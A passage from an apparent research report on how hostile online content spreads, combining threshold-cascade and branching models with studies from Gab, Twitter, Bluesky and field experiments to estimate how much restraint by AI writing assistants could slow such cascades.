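The early phase of a threshold cascade is thus a simple contagion confined to vulnerable nodes. At 5.5 contacts, restraint by 10% of people rules out global cascades only because the network is already close to the point where they would end without any restraint. At four contacts, the same 10% leaves the network well inside the range where global cascades occur. With this threshold, the product never rises much above 1.94 at any z, so blocking about half of the nodes at random is always enough to prevent them. The previous section's scale-free networks had no such upper limit.

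Below the critical fraction, blocking shrinks the vulnerable cluster, so a given post is less likely to start a global cascade. Blocking should do less to limit the size of a cascade that does start, because stable nodes join once the vulnerable ones have acted. In a trial, very large cascades would then be rarer but might be nearly as large as before.

The exact percentages depend on the assumption that everyone has the same threshold. Watts found that varied thresholds allow global cascades in more networks, because some well-connected people then have low thresholds and are ideal early adopters. More people would therefore have to hold back in such networks. The formula also applies to infinitely large networks, where the upper end of the range is about 5.8 contacts. It was slightly higher in Watts's simulations with 1,000 nodes, so rare large cascades may still occur in a small network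 at six contacts.

Sharp tipping points may disappear when many people start at once and their thresholds vary widely. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Thresholds on Social Contagion with Multiple Initiators* (Karampourniotis, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2015) simulated cascades with a mean threshold of 0.5, in which up to a large share of the network were starters. When thresholds were similar, the cascade jumped from small to very large once the starters passed a critical fraction, but when thresholds varied widely, it grew smoothly as starters were added. If hostile posting also grows smoothly, there is no critical percentage of restraining nodes to aim for, but every prevented starter reduces the total a little.

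### A steady supply of hostile posts

The critical fractions in the table are for one starting node. Ruan and colleagues also studied a population in which anyone who isn't blocked may act at any time, whatever their contacts do. With their mean of seven contacts and threshold of 0.2, z × P(X ≤ 3) is 0.57, so a single starting node could not set off a global cascade even if nobody were blocked.

With a spontaneous rate of 0.0005 per time step, by contrast, everyone who isn't blocked eventually acts. Isolated adopters accumulate until some stable nodes have two or three active contacts. These nodes then act and tip others, and small local cascades merge into a large one. A larger r slows this down, but the rapid phase disappears only when r reaches about 0.7. After that, growth comes mostly from people acting of their own accord. The network of unblocked nodes doesn't break into small pieces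 until r reaches 1 − 1/7, or about 86%.

A single post about the new families, when nobody else is thinking about the subject, resembles the case of one starting node. If a burglary in the street prompts dozens of residents to write hostile posts independently, the case with spontaneous adopters fits better, and the spread would only slow if a tenth or a quarter of them held back. This is a serious limitation, because news events and organised campaigns produce many independent posts in this way. An assistant that also declined to write the original posts would reduce the rate of spontaneous starts, which blocking people from following others doesn't do.

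The model probably understates what slowing can achieve, because nobody in it stops once they have started. *Control of cascading failures using protective measures* (2024) adds recovery to a threshold model and finds that the cascade stops above a critical recovery probability. Residents who lose interest in a quarrel after a few days would have a similar effect, so if restraint delays the rapid phase long enough, it may never begin.

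### Silent contacts

Blocked nodes in Ruan and colleagues' model hinder the spread because they don't act themselves and still count when others consider what share of their contacts has acted. For example, a woman with ten contacts and a threshold of 20% acts once two of them have acted. If five of her contacts use restraining assistants, two of the other five must act before she does. If the five with assistants had left the network instead, one active contact among the remaining five would have been enough to reach her threshold.

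This second effect disappears if her threshold is a fixed number of people rather than a proportion. If she waits for two people to insult the new families, it makes no difference to her how many others have said nothing. Her silent contacts still reduce the number of insults, but only by not adding to them. Macy and Evtushenko associate proportional thresholds with situations in which people who don't take part influence others against joining in, for instance because a majority might disapprove.

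Whether people respond to the number of others joining in or to the fraction probably depends on what they can see. In a chat group of twelve neighbours, everyone can tell that nine have not joined in. A public post typically shows how many people shared it but not how many read it without sharing, so a number seems more plausible than a fraction there. Restraint would then lose one of its two effects where audiences are largest.

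If an assistant softens a member's insult into a polite complaint about the new families, the group sees no additional insult, but it does see one more person who objects to the families. Someone who waits for enough others to object before joining in may count her among them. A refusal avoids this if the member then posts nothing.

The choice between numbers and fractions matters most for hubs. *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), a textbook, points out that because hubs have so many contacts, they easily reach a fixed number of active ones but have difficulty reaching a fixed fraction. A person with 1,000 contacts needs only two of them to act if her threshold is two, but 200 if it is 20%. With fractional thresholds, most hubs therefore resist hostile content without any help from an assistant. This fits Watts's finding that global cascades from random starting nodes are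 less likely when the number of contacts varies widely from person to person than when it is similar for everyone, given the same mean. Simple contagion, by contrast, spreads more easily through hubs, which is why immunizing them works so well against it.

A hub that starts the cascade is another matter. If the vulnerable cluster contains a fraction S of all nodes, a starting node with k contacts has at least one contact in it with probability

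1 − (1 − S)^k

If S is 1%, this is about 10% for someone with ten contacts and over 99% for someone with 500. Restraining a hub's own hostile posts could therefore prevent many global cascades, but restraining its response to other people's posts would prevent few.

### Wide bridges

Real social networks contain many groups in which everybody knows everybody else, while random networks contain few, and these groups make complex contagion easier. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) defines a contagion as complex if it spreads to a person only after contact with two or more active sources. A cold can spread through repeated exposure to one source. If each exposure carries a probability P of infection, E exposures infect with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they all come from the same person. In a complex contagion, a neighbour who sends the hostile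 post ten times still counts as one source.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might wait for several sources. Taking part may be less risky, or achieve more, once others have joined. A surprising story is more credible from several people than from one. An action seems legitimate when friends take part. Emotions also build up when people gather. Legitimacy seems to best explain why the woman waited for three neighbours, though a rumour about a crime would also depend on credibility.

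This changes the role of links between distant parts of a network. Such links speed up the spread of news and diseases, because one traveller can carry either to a new place. But one person who carries an insult into a group of strangers is only one source, and the insult will spread no further if everybody there needs two sources before repeating it. Complex contagion needs wide bridges, meaning enough links between two groups for people in the second to see several active sources in the first. *Complex contagions* (2022) explains that strong ties tend to form wide bridges because close friends share other friends, which is why many innovations have spread from one place to the next. Wide bridges can also form over long distances on sites such as Facebook.

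In *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*, Guilbeault and Centola (2021) simulated a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked to its eight nearest neighbours, and then rewired links at random. Rewiring shortens the average path between nodes and speeds up simple contagion. But with thresholds of two to four, it destroyed wide bridges and made global cascades much less frequent.

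When only some people hold back, they could have the most effect at bridges that are just wide enough for the insult to cross. Suppose that exactly two people belong to both the residents' group and a group in the next street, and that everyone in the next street has a threshold of two. If each of the two independently has a 10% chance of holding back, the insult fails to cross 19% of the time. With a threshold of one, it would fail only if both held back, which would happen 1% of the time. Over a chain of ten such bridges, the insult would reach the end 12% of the time with a threshold of two and 90% of the time with a threshold of one.

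A third shared member removes most of this advantage. The insult then fails to cross a bridge only 2.8% of the time and crosses ten in a row about 75% of the time. People in a close-knit group usually have even more sources beyond the number needed for them to pass the insult on, since they see the posts of many other members. Restraint by a minority may therefore have little effect on hostility inside the group where it began but still keep it from reaching other groups.

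Close-knit groups also help a complex contagion start. *Echo chambers and viral misinformation* simulated a threshold model in which a message began inside a tightly connected cluster whose members were no more inclined to believe it than anyone else. At a threshold of 0.27, the chance of a global cascade was about 65% in a fully random network and more than 85% at the degree of clustering most favorable to spread.

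The argument about bridges depends on people keeping strictly to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) instead allows people sometimes to act with fewer active contacts than their threshold requires. Long ties then speed up the spread again, because a single carrier occasionally starts a new cluster elsewhere. Under strict thresholds, isolated long-distance links are harmless, and efforts to slow a contagion should focus on the wide bridges. Messages forwarded by distant acquaintances also matter if people sometimes act below their thresholds.

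Neither model is likely to be completely right. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) uses strict thresholds, but it also describes a more general model in which people add up their recent exposures and differ in how many they need before they act. Depending on those numbers, behavior in the model spreads like a disease, like a threshold cascade or in some way between the two. Finding out where hostile sharing falls on this scale would require records of actual cascades.

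### Choosing which nodes to block

Someone who could decide who holds back would want the smallest set of people whose restraint stops the spread. Kuhlman, Kumar and colleagues (2010), in *Finding Critical Nodes for Inhibiting Diffusion of Complex Contagions in Social Networks*, studied this problem for rumours, undesirable fads and mob behaviour. They use the term "critical nodes" for the nodes to remove.

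They proved that the problem is NP-hard, and that even approximating the best solution within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient method can guarantee on every network a result at most twice as bad as the best possible, or even at most a thousand times as bad.

Complex contagion can make such choices awkward because the value of blocking one person depends on who else is blocked. Suppose three of a man's contacts have posted insults and his threshold is two. Blocking any one of the three leaves two and changes nothing for him, but blocking two of them stops him and everyone who was waiting for him. A method that ranks people by how much blocking each one alone would achieve gives all three a score of zero.

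The proof concerns the worst possible networks, and ordinary ones may be easier. Kuhlman and colleagues developed heuristics, which are fast but carry no guarantee, and report that they performed well on networks from the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the technology forum Slashdot. *Complex Contagions: A Decade in Review* (2017) lists two later heuristics for the same purpose. But like targeted immunization, these methods need a map of the network, and preferably each person's threshold. An assistant's developer would have little idea how many insults each person would have to see before joining in.

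Choosing the best-connected people is less reliable for complex contagion than for simple contagion. Guilbeault and Centola compared ways of selecting people to start a complex contagion in 74 networks of American adolescents, with thresholds from two to six. They scored each person by how well wide bridges connect that person's surroundings to the rest of the network. Starting with the highest scorer led to significantly more adopters than starting with the person who had the most contacts. Counting contacts therefore misses something important about who spreads a complex contagion, but the study doesn't show which people should hold back, because good starting points need not be good points to block.

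Removing an account and silencing it can also have different effects. With numerical thresholds, the effects are the same. With fractional thresholds, suspending an account reduces its contacts' total number of contacts, so fewer active ones may be enough to draw them in. An account that stays but says nothing still counts towards that total and makes them harder to draw in. This favours an assistant's restraint over a platform's suspension of the same person, provided that others notice the silence.

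### Converting a majority is a different problem

In another well-known result about minorities, *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011) reports that a committed minority can rapidly reverse the opinion of an entire population once it exceeds about 10%. This does not show that hostile content would stop spreading if a tenth of people used a restraining assistant.

The model behind this figure, described in *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2012), is about persuasion. Each person holds one of two opinions or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker tells a random contact one of the speaker's opinions. If the listener already holds it, both of them drop the other opinion. If not, the listener adds it. Committed people speak by the same rules, but they never change their own opinion.

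If everyone can talk to everyone else and the committed group is smaller than about 10% of the population, the time it needs to convert the rest grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population it effectively never succeeds. Above 10%, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so converting a million people takes about twice as long as converting a thousand. Simulations on random and scale-free networks gave qualitatively similar results. Xie and colleagues added a second committed group on the opposing side. Full consensus is then impossible, and the size one group needs to win a quick majority depends on the size of the other.

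Committed people in this model win others over because they keep voicing their opinion. If a tenth of the population held the minority opinion but never mentioned it, the majority would not change. A restraining assistant only withholds messages, so it can't convert people this way. But it doesn't need to convert anyone to stop a cascade, because Ruan and colleagues' blocked nodes work even if nobody's opinion of the new families changes.

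The 10% figure in the table above, for a network with a mean of 5.5 contacts, is a coincidence. It comes from a different model and rises to 42% when the mean falls to four. The term "committed minority" better describes a hostile group whose members repeat the same accusations every day and ignore every reply.

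## What recorded cascades of hostile content look like

Researchers have recorded cascades of hostile content on Gab, Twitter, Reddit and Bluesky. These records give rough values for R and show fairly clearly who shares the content, but they contain little direct evidence on thresholds.

### Rebuilding a cascade

Suppose Anna posts an insult about the new families on a public site. Ben, who follows her, reshares it. Carla, who follows Anna and Ben, reshares it next, and then Dan, who follows all three, does the same. Eve follows none of them, but she finds the post through a search and reshares it too. The platform doesn't record where each of them saw the post, so researchers infer who got it from whom, and they use different methods to do so.

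*Spread of hate speech in online social media* assumes that people got a post from the first sharer they follow, and counts only people connected to the author through such links. By this rule, Ben, Carla and Dan all got the post from Anna, and Eve is not counted. The cascade has a size of 4, a depth of 1 and a structural virality (the average distance between two messages) of 1.5. Huang instead credits the most recent earlier sharer a person follows, or the author if the person follows none of them. Carla then got the post from Ben, Dan got it from Carla, and Eve is assigned to Anna, so the size is 5, the depth 3 and the structural virality 2.0.

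The same events can produce either tree, so depths from different studies are hard to compare. Some reshares are also missing from the data. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) reports that its cascades, which were rebuilt from repost times, omit reposts deleted before collection.

Depth matters because it determines how many messages a single refusal can prevent. In the second tree, preventing Ben's reshare removes three messages, preventing Carla's removes two, and preventing Dan's or Eve's removes one. The average is 1.75, which is also the average depth of the four reshares. These two averages are equal in any tree. But Carla and Dan both follow Anna and might have seen the post without Ben, so counts based on recorded chains can be too high.

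### Rough values of R

Solving the formula for mean cascade size for R gives R = 1 − 1/size, which is simply the proportion of messages that are reshares. The two studies that report mean sizes lead to very different values:

| Cascades | Mean size | Rough R |
|---|---|---|
| Gab, all posts by hateful users | 1.27 | 0.21 |
| Gab, all posts by non-hateful users | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Gab, posts in topics by hateful users | 1.60 | 0.38 |
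| Gab, posts in topics by non-hateful users | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Twitter, hateful tweets | 22.10 | 0.95 |
| Twitter, normal tweets | 2.73 | 0.63 |

The Gab study classified accounts, rather than individual posts, as hateful or non-hateful. It started with 1,863 accounts that had each written at least ten posts containing slurs from a list, then used the repost network to find similar accounts. It classified 1,055 accounts as hateful and 62,827 as non-hateful. Posts by the hateful group spread significantly further, but the difference was small and disappeared within Gab's membership groups. At these values of R, preventing 10% of shares would reduce the mean cascade size by only 2% to 6%. Posts by hateful users had a mean cascade depth of 0.13, so at least 87% of them got no reshares, since any reshare makes the depth at least 1.

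The study also reports that hateful users were the early resharers of other hateful users' posts. This finding is partly circular, because the method used reposts of hateful accounts, among other signals, to classify an account as hateful.

Maarouf and colleagues compared 991 hateful tweets with 24,228 normal ones, all labeled by crowdworkers. Their paper reports an average of 22.10 retweets for hateful tweets and 2.73 for normal ones, but these figures match its overall mean only if they include the original tweet, so the table lists them as cascade sizes. Hateful cascades lasted 310 hours on average, and normal ones lasted 48. Mean structural virality was 0.52 for hateful tweets and 0.23 for normal ones. Any cascade with a reshare has a structural virality of at least 1, so at least 48% of the hateful tweets had no reshares.

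An R of 0.95 is probably too high, because widely shared posts were more likely to be sampled. The collection began as a sample of individual tweets, and Maarouf and colleagues replaced each retweet with the original. A post with a thousand retweets therefore had many more chances to enter the sample than a post with none. If every cascade had entered in this way and sharing followed the Poisson model, the mean size in the sample would be 1 / (1 − R)², and R would be about 0.79 for hateful tweets and 0.39 for normal ones. At an R of 0.79, preventing a tenth of shares would reduce the mean cascade by about 27%, compared with about two thirds at 0.95.

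A third source, *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026), gives a similar figure. It recorded the posts of 73,136 Nigerian users of X (formerly Twitter) before an experiment. Each user posted an average of about four hateful messages a month, of which 3.1 were reposts, so R was about 0.8. For all their posts, R was 0.76, so hateful messages were not much more likely than others to be reposts. Both figures are too high if these users reposted people outside the study more often than those people reposted them, which seems likely for ordinary users who follow celebrities.

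### What the averages hide

Most hostile posts get no responses, and a few get many. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. In the random part of this sample, 706 tweets were hateful. About 67% of them drew no interactions in their first ten minutes, while 11% drew four fifths of all the interactions. The top 1%, only around seven tweets, received about half. Interactions include more than reshares, but reshares are probably distributed about as unequally.

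With such unequal data, R can be misleading even if the sample is perfect. Suppose 99 of 100 hostile posts get no reshares and one, from a famous account, gets 2,110, all directly from the original post. The mean size is then 22.1, as in the Twitter study, and the formula again gives an R of 0.95. Preventing 10% of reshares would lower the mean to 7.1 in the branching model, but only to 20 in this example, because no reshare leads to any others.

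It therefore matters who starts the large cascades. Maarouf and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics of authors and tweets, including follower count. Hateful tweets still had cascades seven times as large as those of normal tweets, according to the published coefficient (the paper gives eight). When the author had a verified account, which at the time was a sign of public prominence, the difference between hateful and normal tweets was 3.5 times greater for size but only 1.2 times greater for structural virality. One would expect this if the additional reshares came mostly from the author's own audience and not through long chains. However, only 5% of all cascades started from verified accounts, so these estimates may depend on a few dozen hateful tweets.

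Hateful tweets that mentioned another user spread less than those that didn't. An attack on the new families as a group might therefore spread more than an attack that names one of their members.

*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* puts even more emphasis on who wrote the post. It classifies users as highly hateful if they have made five or more hateful posts. These users started 56% of the cascades above size 50 on Twitter, 70% on Reddit (where a cascade is a tree of comments) and 88% on Gab. The hatefulness of the post itself made no significant difference on Twitter or Gab and only a small one on Reddit.

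This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, someone who posts constantly will reach five hateful posts sooner than someone who rarely posts, and will also start more large cascades. The paper found that hatefulness was almost unrelated to follower counts and account age, but neither measures how much a person posts. Second, the paper relied on automatic classifiers, and Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tested could reliably separate hateful tweets from offensive ones. Misclassification would blur differences between posts more than differences between authors, since an author's label depends on several posts. The author's record is probably a useful predictor, but Maarouf and colleagues' human labels suggest that the content matters too.

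### One large audience or long chains

The most recent cascades on record are the six that Huang collected on Bluesky between January and April 2026. They come from the 2,000 most reposted English-language posts of that period, so they are all large and cannot be used to estimate mean cascade size. They can be used to distinguish direct reposts of the author's post from reposts of reposts. Three of the original posts used coded language, such as expressions of concern about national security, and three were openly confrontational.

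| Original post | Reposts directly from the author | Further reposts per repost | Fall in reposts if 10% are prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded, anti-trans | 84% | 0.16 | 12% |
| Coded, Islamophobic | 93% | 0.07 | 11% |
| Coded, against diversity programmes | 88% | 0.12 | 11% |
| Explicit, anti-trans | 18% | 0.82 | 39% |
| Explicit, Islamophobic | 44% | 0.56 | 20% |
| Explicit, antisemitic | 43% | 0.57 | 21% |

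The third column gives the value of R that matters once the author has posted, and the last column applies the branching model to it. Preventing one repost removes little more than that repost in the coded cascades, but six or more messages on average in the explicit ones. This is because the average depth of the reposts in the explicit cascades must be at least half the structural virality, which was between 11.5 and 13.3.

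As the first section described, nearly everyone who reposted the coded posts took a hostile stance, while most of those who reposted the explicit ones did not. Harmless posts can also spread in long chains. A post about entertainment that Huang used for comparison had a depth of 40 and about 0.74 further reposts per repost.

The coded cascades may look star-shaped partly because the method counts anyone who followed no earlier sharer as having got the post from its author. In the anti-trans cascade, about half of the sharers had no follow link to any of the others. Follow links could account for at most 8% to 24% of the coded cascades, compared with 87% of the harmless one. Huang takes this as a sign that the platform's feeds, rather than chains of followers, spread the coded posts. But some of these people may have seen a repost by someone they don't follow, or a link in a private chat.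 If so, the values of 0.07 to 0.16 are too low.

The older data also contain few long chains. On Gab, fewer than one in 10,000 cascades by hateful users went deeper than four levels. When a hostile post spreads very widely among people who agree with it, the most likely explanation seems to be that one account or feed showed it to many people at once. In that case, readers' assistants would do little to slow it, but an assistant that declined to help the author write the post might prevent the whole cascade.

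### One exposure or several

A direct test of thresholds would need a record of every hostile post that people saw before they shared one. The closest studies measured other kinds of content.

In *Universality, criticality and complexity of information propagation in social media*, Notarmuzi, Castellano and colleagues (2021) analysed the timing of about 905 million posts with hashtags or similar tags on six platforms, including Twitter, Telegram, Weibo and Parler. They divided each tag's history into bursts of activity and compared the bursts' sizes and durations with those predicted by a branching process and by a model from the physics of magnets, in which each person has their own opinion and responds to both their contacts and outside news.

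Each model was the better fit for about half of the tags. Popular tags about music and television mostly looked like simple contagion, while tags about political and social controversies looked like complex contagion. Hostile posts often accompany such controversies, so some hostile campaigns probably spread by complex contagion. But the method uses only the times of posts, not who saw which posts, so it cannot rule out other causes of the same bursts of posts.

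The study also found that nearly 20% of the tags were within 5% of the critical point, where activity is on the verge of sustaining itself. These tags contained 53% of all posts. For tags that fit the branching model, being within 5% corresponds to an R of about 0.95 or more. So R can be low for the typical topic but high for the topics that produce most of the activity, where a little restraint has the largest effect.

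*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) used automated Twitter accounts to test the effect of the number of sources more directly. A model based on how many different accounts exposed a user to a message predicted retweets better than one based only on the total number of exposures. The messages were not hostile, and people may need more encouragement to share an insult than a harmless message.

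*The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013) finds that each exposure simply makes a response more likely, once the analysis accounts for which posts people were likely to have seen, since they overlook many in their feeds. Displaying how many friends have already shared something raises the probability further. This added effect resembles a threshold, but it depends on the site's design.

The kind of action probably matters too. The 2017 review *Complex contagions* observes that share and retweet buttons let content spread as a simple contagion, but also reports that political hashtags behaved like complex ones. Writing one's own insult about the new families under one's own name takes more effort and courage than tapping a button. If that difference matters, the branching model better describes reposts of hostile content, while threshold models better describe pile-ups of newly written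 attacks, where people are also more likely to use an assistant.

Recorded cascades of coded hostility mostly stayed within one community. In Huang's data, 4% to 12% of sharers whose community was known belonged to a different community from the original author. A complex contagion that failed to cross narrow bridges between communities would produce this pattern, but so would a simple contagion among people who share a dislike and mostly follow each other.

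### A few accounts

A small minority of accounts writes and shares most hostile content. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) examined 110 million messages from the platform Parler. Users posted an average of 0.93 hateful messages each, but the median was 0 and the maximum was 25,127. On Gab, accounts classified as hateful made up 0.3% of users but wrote almost 19% of all posts.

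The concentration was less extreme among the Nigerian users, but still high. Half of them posted fewer than 0.86 hateful messages a month, and a quarter posted more than 3.29. Given the average of 3.9, the most hateful quarter must have posted at least 72% of the total. If an assistant prevented all of its users' hateful posts, q would be at least 72% if only the most hateful quarter used it, and at most 28% if everyone in the other three quarters used it instead.

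In hate groups on Facebook, a few dominant members may also keep the others active. *Leader-driven or Leaderless* (Nefriana, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined ten years of posts from 24 groups hostile to Jews or Muslims. When a few members wrote more of a group's posts, the group tended to receive more likes, comments and shares afterwards. The study was observational, and popular groups might also attract people who post a lot.

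The most active users are the most hostile on some platforms but not on others. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that the most active commenters on news sites had a higher proportion of hateful comments than the rest. *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (Blumer and Kleinberg, 2024), which covered nearly 500 million comments, found the most toxicity among the most active users on Reddit but among the least active on Wikipedia. An assistant's developer therefore couldn't identify the most hostile accounts from their activity alone.

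### Does one hostile comment lead to another?

If a hostile comment provokes harsher replies, preventing that comment also prevents some of the replies. But hostile replies may follow hostile comments only because hostile people gather in the same threads, in which case preventing one comment has little effect on the others.

Suppose the residents' group has two equally long threads. In the gardening thread, 10% of comments are hostile, compared with 60% in the thread about the new families. Nobody's comments affect anybody else's. Across the two threads, 53% of replies to hostile comments are hostile, compared with 25% of replies to other comments. A researcher who combined the threads would see what looked like strong contagion, even though there was none.

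Many findings about toxic conversations are correlations that don't establish a cause. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) examined more than 85,300 Twitter conversations and found that they tended to be more toxic overall when the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports that toxic conversations had larger, wider and deeper reply trees but fewer follow links among participants. This may be because strangers are quicker to insult each other, or because controversial subjects attract both strangers and insults.

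It is unclear whether threads generally become more hostile as they go on. *The Chilling* (2025) found that in replies to journalists, both attackers and bystanders wrote more toxic messages deeper in the thread. The journalists' supporters appeared only in the early stages, so part of any overall rise in toxicity came from friendlier people leaving. But *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) found that on Reddit, toxicity usually faded within two or three levels of replies.

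Comparing people with themselves over time removes some of the problem. In *Will You Become the Next Troll?*, Sun and Hilbert (2025) analysed 13.5 million comments that 826 of the most active Reddit accounts posted in 2016 and 2017. They tried to predict whether each comment would be trolling, which they defined broadly to include provocation, repeated commenting and misinformation. Their models assign each account a "state" that summarises whatever in its recent past helps predict its next comment.

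An account that had entered a trolling state had a 76% chance of staying in it, so habit plays a large part. Replying to a trolling comment also made an account more likely to enter or remain in that state, with a probability of 72%. Because the comparison is within each account, permanent differences between people can't explain the effect of replying, but changes of mood could, since someone who is already angry may look for a quarrel. Each account posted at least 9,642 comments in two years, far more than ordinary users do.

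Other evidence suggests that the setting affects how toxic people are. *From Toxicity to Conformity* (2025), a study of Telegram, found that the toxicity of users' messages strongly matched that of the chat they were in, and it cites earlier work in which Reddit users quickly adapted to the norms of each political forum. But people also carry some of their behaviour from one setting to another. *Politically-engaged Redditors tend to be more toxic* (Dolan, 2023) reports on an analysis of 6.3 million Reddit users in which those active in partisan forums wrote more toxic comments even in non-political forums.

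Most people's tone changes little over time. In the Twitter debate about Covid-19 vaccines, average toxicity rose, but *Dynamics of toxic behavior in the Covid-19 vaccination debate* (2023) found no trend in about 86% of users. About 10% became more toxic and 4% less. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) estimates that a 1% drop in exposure to toxic content reduces engagement with it by only 0.16%, which suggests that existing preferences matter more than what people see.

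Approval from others might also encourage further hostility, but the evidence for this is mixed. Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, looked at what people on Gab posted after writing a hateful message. In the short term, likes and supportive replies were followed by posts that were less toxic. This may be partly because an unusually hateful post is likely to be followed by a milder one anyway.

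The review *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* found only two suitable studies of whether people who see more hate online also post more of it, too few to settle the question. The combined association was positive, at 0.36 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.75. Both studies were correlational, so even a precise estimate would not have shown whether seeing hate leads people to post it or whether people inclined to post hate see more of it.

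If hostility is contagious, it seems to spread mainly between people on the same political side. *How social media users adopt the toxic behaviors of ingroup and outgroup accounts* (Zoizner and Levy, 2025) compared about a million tweets by 12,481 Israeli users in 2023 with about six million tweets by the accounts they followed. Users were more toxic when people from their own political camp had been toxic. The association with toxicity from the other camp was smaller and less consistent. Rudeness from their own camp was also associated with more intolerance, a more serious form of hostility, towards other political groups.

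These are still associations, and people choose whom to follow. But they suggest that what the hostile residents write to each other may matter more for escalation than their quarrel with the insulted families. An assistant that only refuses to write insulting replies to opponents would miss most of those messages.

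## Experiments on slowing hostile content, on real and simulated platforms

Records of how posts spread cannot show what would have happened if some people had not shared them. Experiments come closer, because researchers choose at random whom to restrain. The most relevant trials did not use AI assistants, but each tested something an assistant could also do: discourage people from sharing hostile posts, hide such posts from readers, interrupt people who were writing them, or limit the number of recipients.

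### A video campaign in Nigeria

From November 2023 to April 2024, X showed some of its Nigerian users a 42-second video in which seven celebrities from different ethnic groups asked people to stop posting hate about other groups. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* covers 73,136 users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two hateful posts. The researchers sorted them into clusters of people who often mentioned each other and assigned about half of the clusters to the video. They then switched each person's assignment with 18% probability, so that some people in the control group had mostly treated contacts and some in the treatment group had mostly untreated ones.

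X delivered the video to only 46% of the treatment group, but those people saw it about 50 times each. Over the 20 weeks, the treatment group as a whole made 2.5% fewer hateful posts than the control group, and 2.6% fewer hateful reposts. Among the people who received the video, hateful posts fell by an estimated 5.5%. About three quarters of the effect remained in the four months after the campaign.

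This lowers R only slightly. If R were 0.8 and everyone on X reposted 2.6% less hate, the mean cascade would shrink by about 9%. The campaign reduced hateful posts by 3.2% among users with a below-median share of hate in their earlier posts, but had no significant effect on the more hateful half. The treatment group also made 4.6% fewer posts overall, so the video may have led people to use X less without making what they wrote any less hateful.

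The researchers tested twice whether the campaign affected people who had not seen the video. They first compared two groups of control users, those whose contacts in the trial were mostly treated and those whose contacts were mostly untreated, and found no difference. But this test was unlikely to detect an effect, because only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted belonged to the trial. Even if all of those accounts had cut their hateful posts by 5.5%, the number of hateful posts available for participants to repost would have fallen by less than 0.2%.

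The second test used 400 accounts outside the trial that received at least 37% of their reposts from participants. By chance, the video campaign covered a larger share of the audience for some of these accounts than for others. For each additional percentage point of an account's reposters in the treatment group, its hateful posts received 2.9% fewer reposts from participants and 2.1% fewer from people outside the trial. The 2.1% drop falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). But when the campaign covered more of their audience, the accounts also lost significantly more of the people outside the trial who had previously reposted their hateful posts. Applied to the accounts' actual audiences, these estimates imply that the campaign cut reposts of their hateful posts by about 53%.

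A 2.9% loss is far more than the direct effect can explain. If one more percentage point of an account's reposters each made 2.6% fewer hateful reposts, the account would directly lose about 0.03% of the hateful reposts it receives. Even if each prevented repost also prevented 19 later ones, as it would at R = 0.95, the loss would be only about 0.5%.

The researchers argue that X's ranking system magnified the effect by ranking posts with fewer reposts lower and showing them to fewer people, including people who had never seen the video. Consistent with this, the effect was concentrated among accounts that posted less than the median. The researchers also checked whether treated users had broken chains of reposts. Broken chains should have changed which people outside the trial ranked high or low among an account's reposters, but the researchers found no such change. However, they could not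 observe X's ranking system directly.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The researchers preregistered the analysis and who saw the video was random, but the estimate rests on only 400 accounts. The 53% also implies a comparison with accounts that have no treated reposters, and few of the 400 can have had none.

If the ranking explanation is right, restraint by assistants could slow hostile posts more on a ranked feed than the branching model predicts, because each prevented repost would also lead the platform to show the post to fewer people. But a large part of one account's audience would have to hold back, since people in the treatment group made at least about 18% of the reposts for a typical account among the 400. An assistant that helps users write polite objections to a hostile post might lead the platform to show it to more people, if the ranking system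 counts every reply as a sign of interest.

### Hiding toxic posts from readers

An assistant that summarises a discussion can leave out the insults, so its user never sees them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested something similar with a browser extension on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 participants in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, and recorded what the participants saw for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid every post and comment above a toxicity threshold from a random half of the participants. The threshold was meant to match text that three in ten people would call toxic. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity, and the hidden posts left almost no visible gap.

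The extension removed about 7% of what participants would have seen in their browsers and lowered the average toxicity of that content by 73%. Participants' own posts and comments then became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter relative to the average, but did not change significantly on YouTube. The Twitter estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 10% to 41%, but it is better evidence that hostility is contagious than the correlations from recorded threads, because participants were randomly assigned to see less of it. Part of the effect may be that people cannot answer an insult they haven't seen, which would also be true if an assistant hid insults.

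The trial did not measure whether participants' friends became less hostile in turn, but a rough calculation suggests how much this could add. Suppose that people read what others write, and that they write e% less hostility for every 1% less they read. If assistants directly prevent 10% of hostile writing, everyone reads less of it and so writes less, which further reduces what everyone reads. The total reduction is about 10% / (1 − e), the same series as for R. On Twitter, a 73% fall in exposure led to a 25% fall in the toxicity of what people wrote, so e is about 0.34 and the total reduction is about 15%. But participants also used Twitter on their phones, where the extension did not work, so their total exposure fell by only about 44%. That would make e about 0.57 and the total reduction about 23%. Hiding posts could therefore reduce escalation by a noticeable but limited amount.

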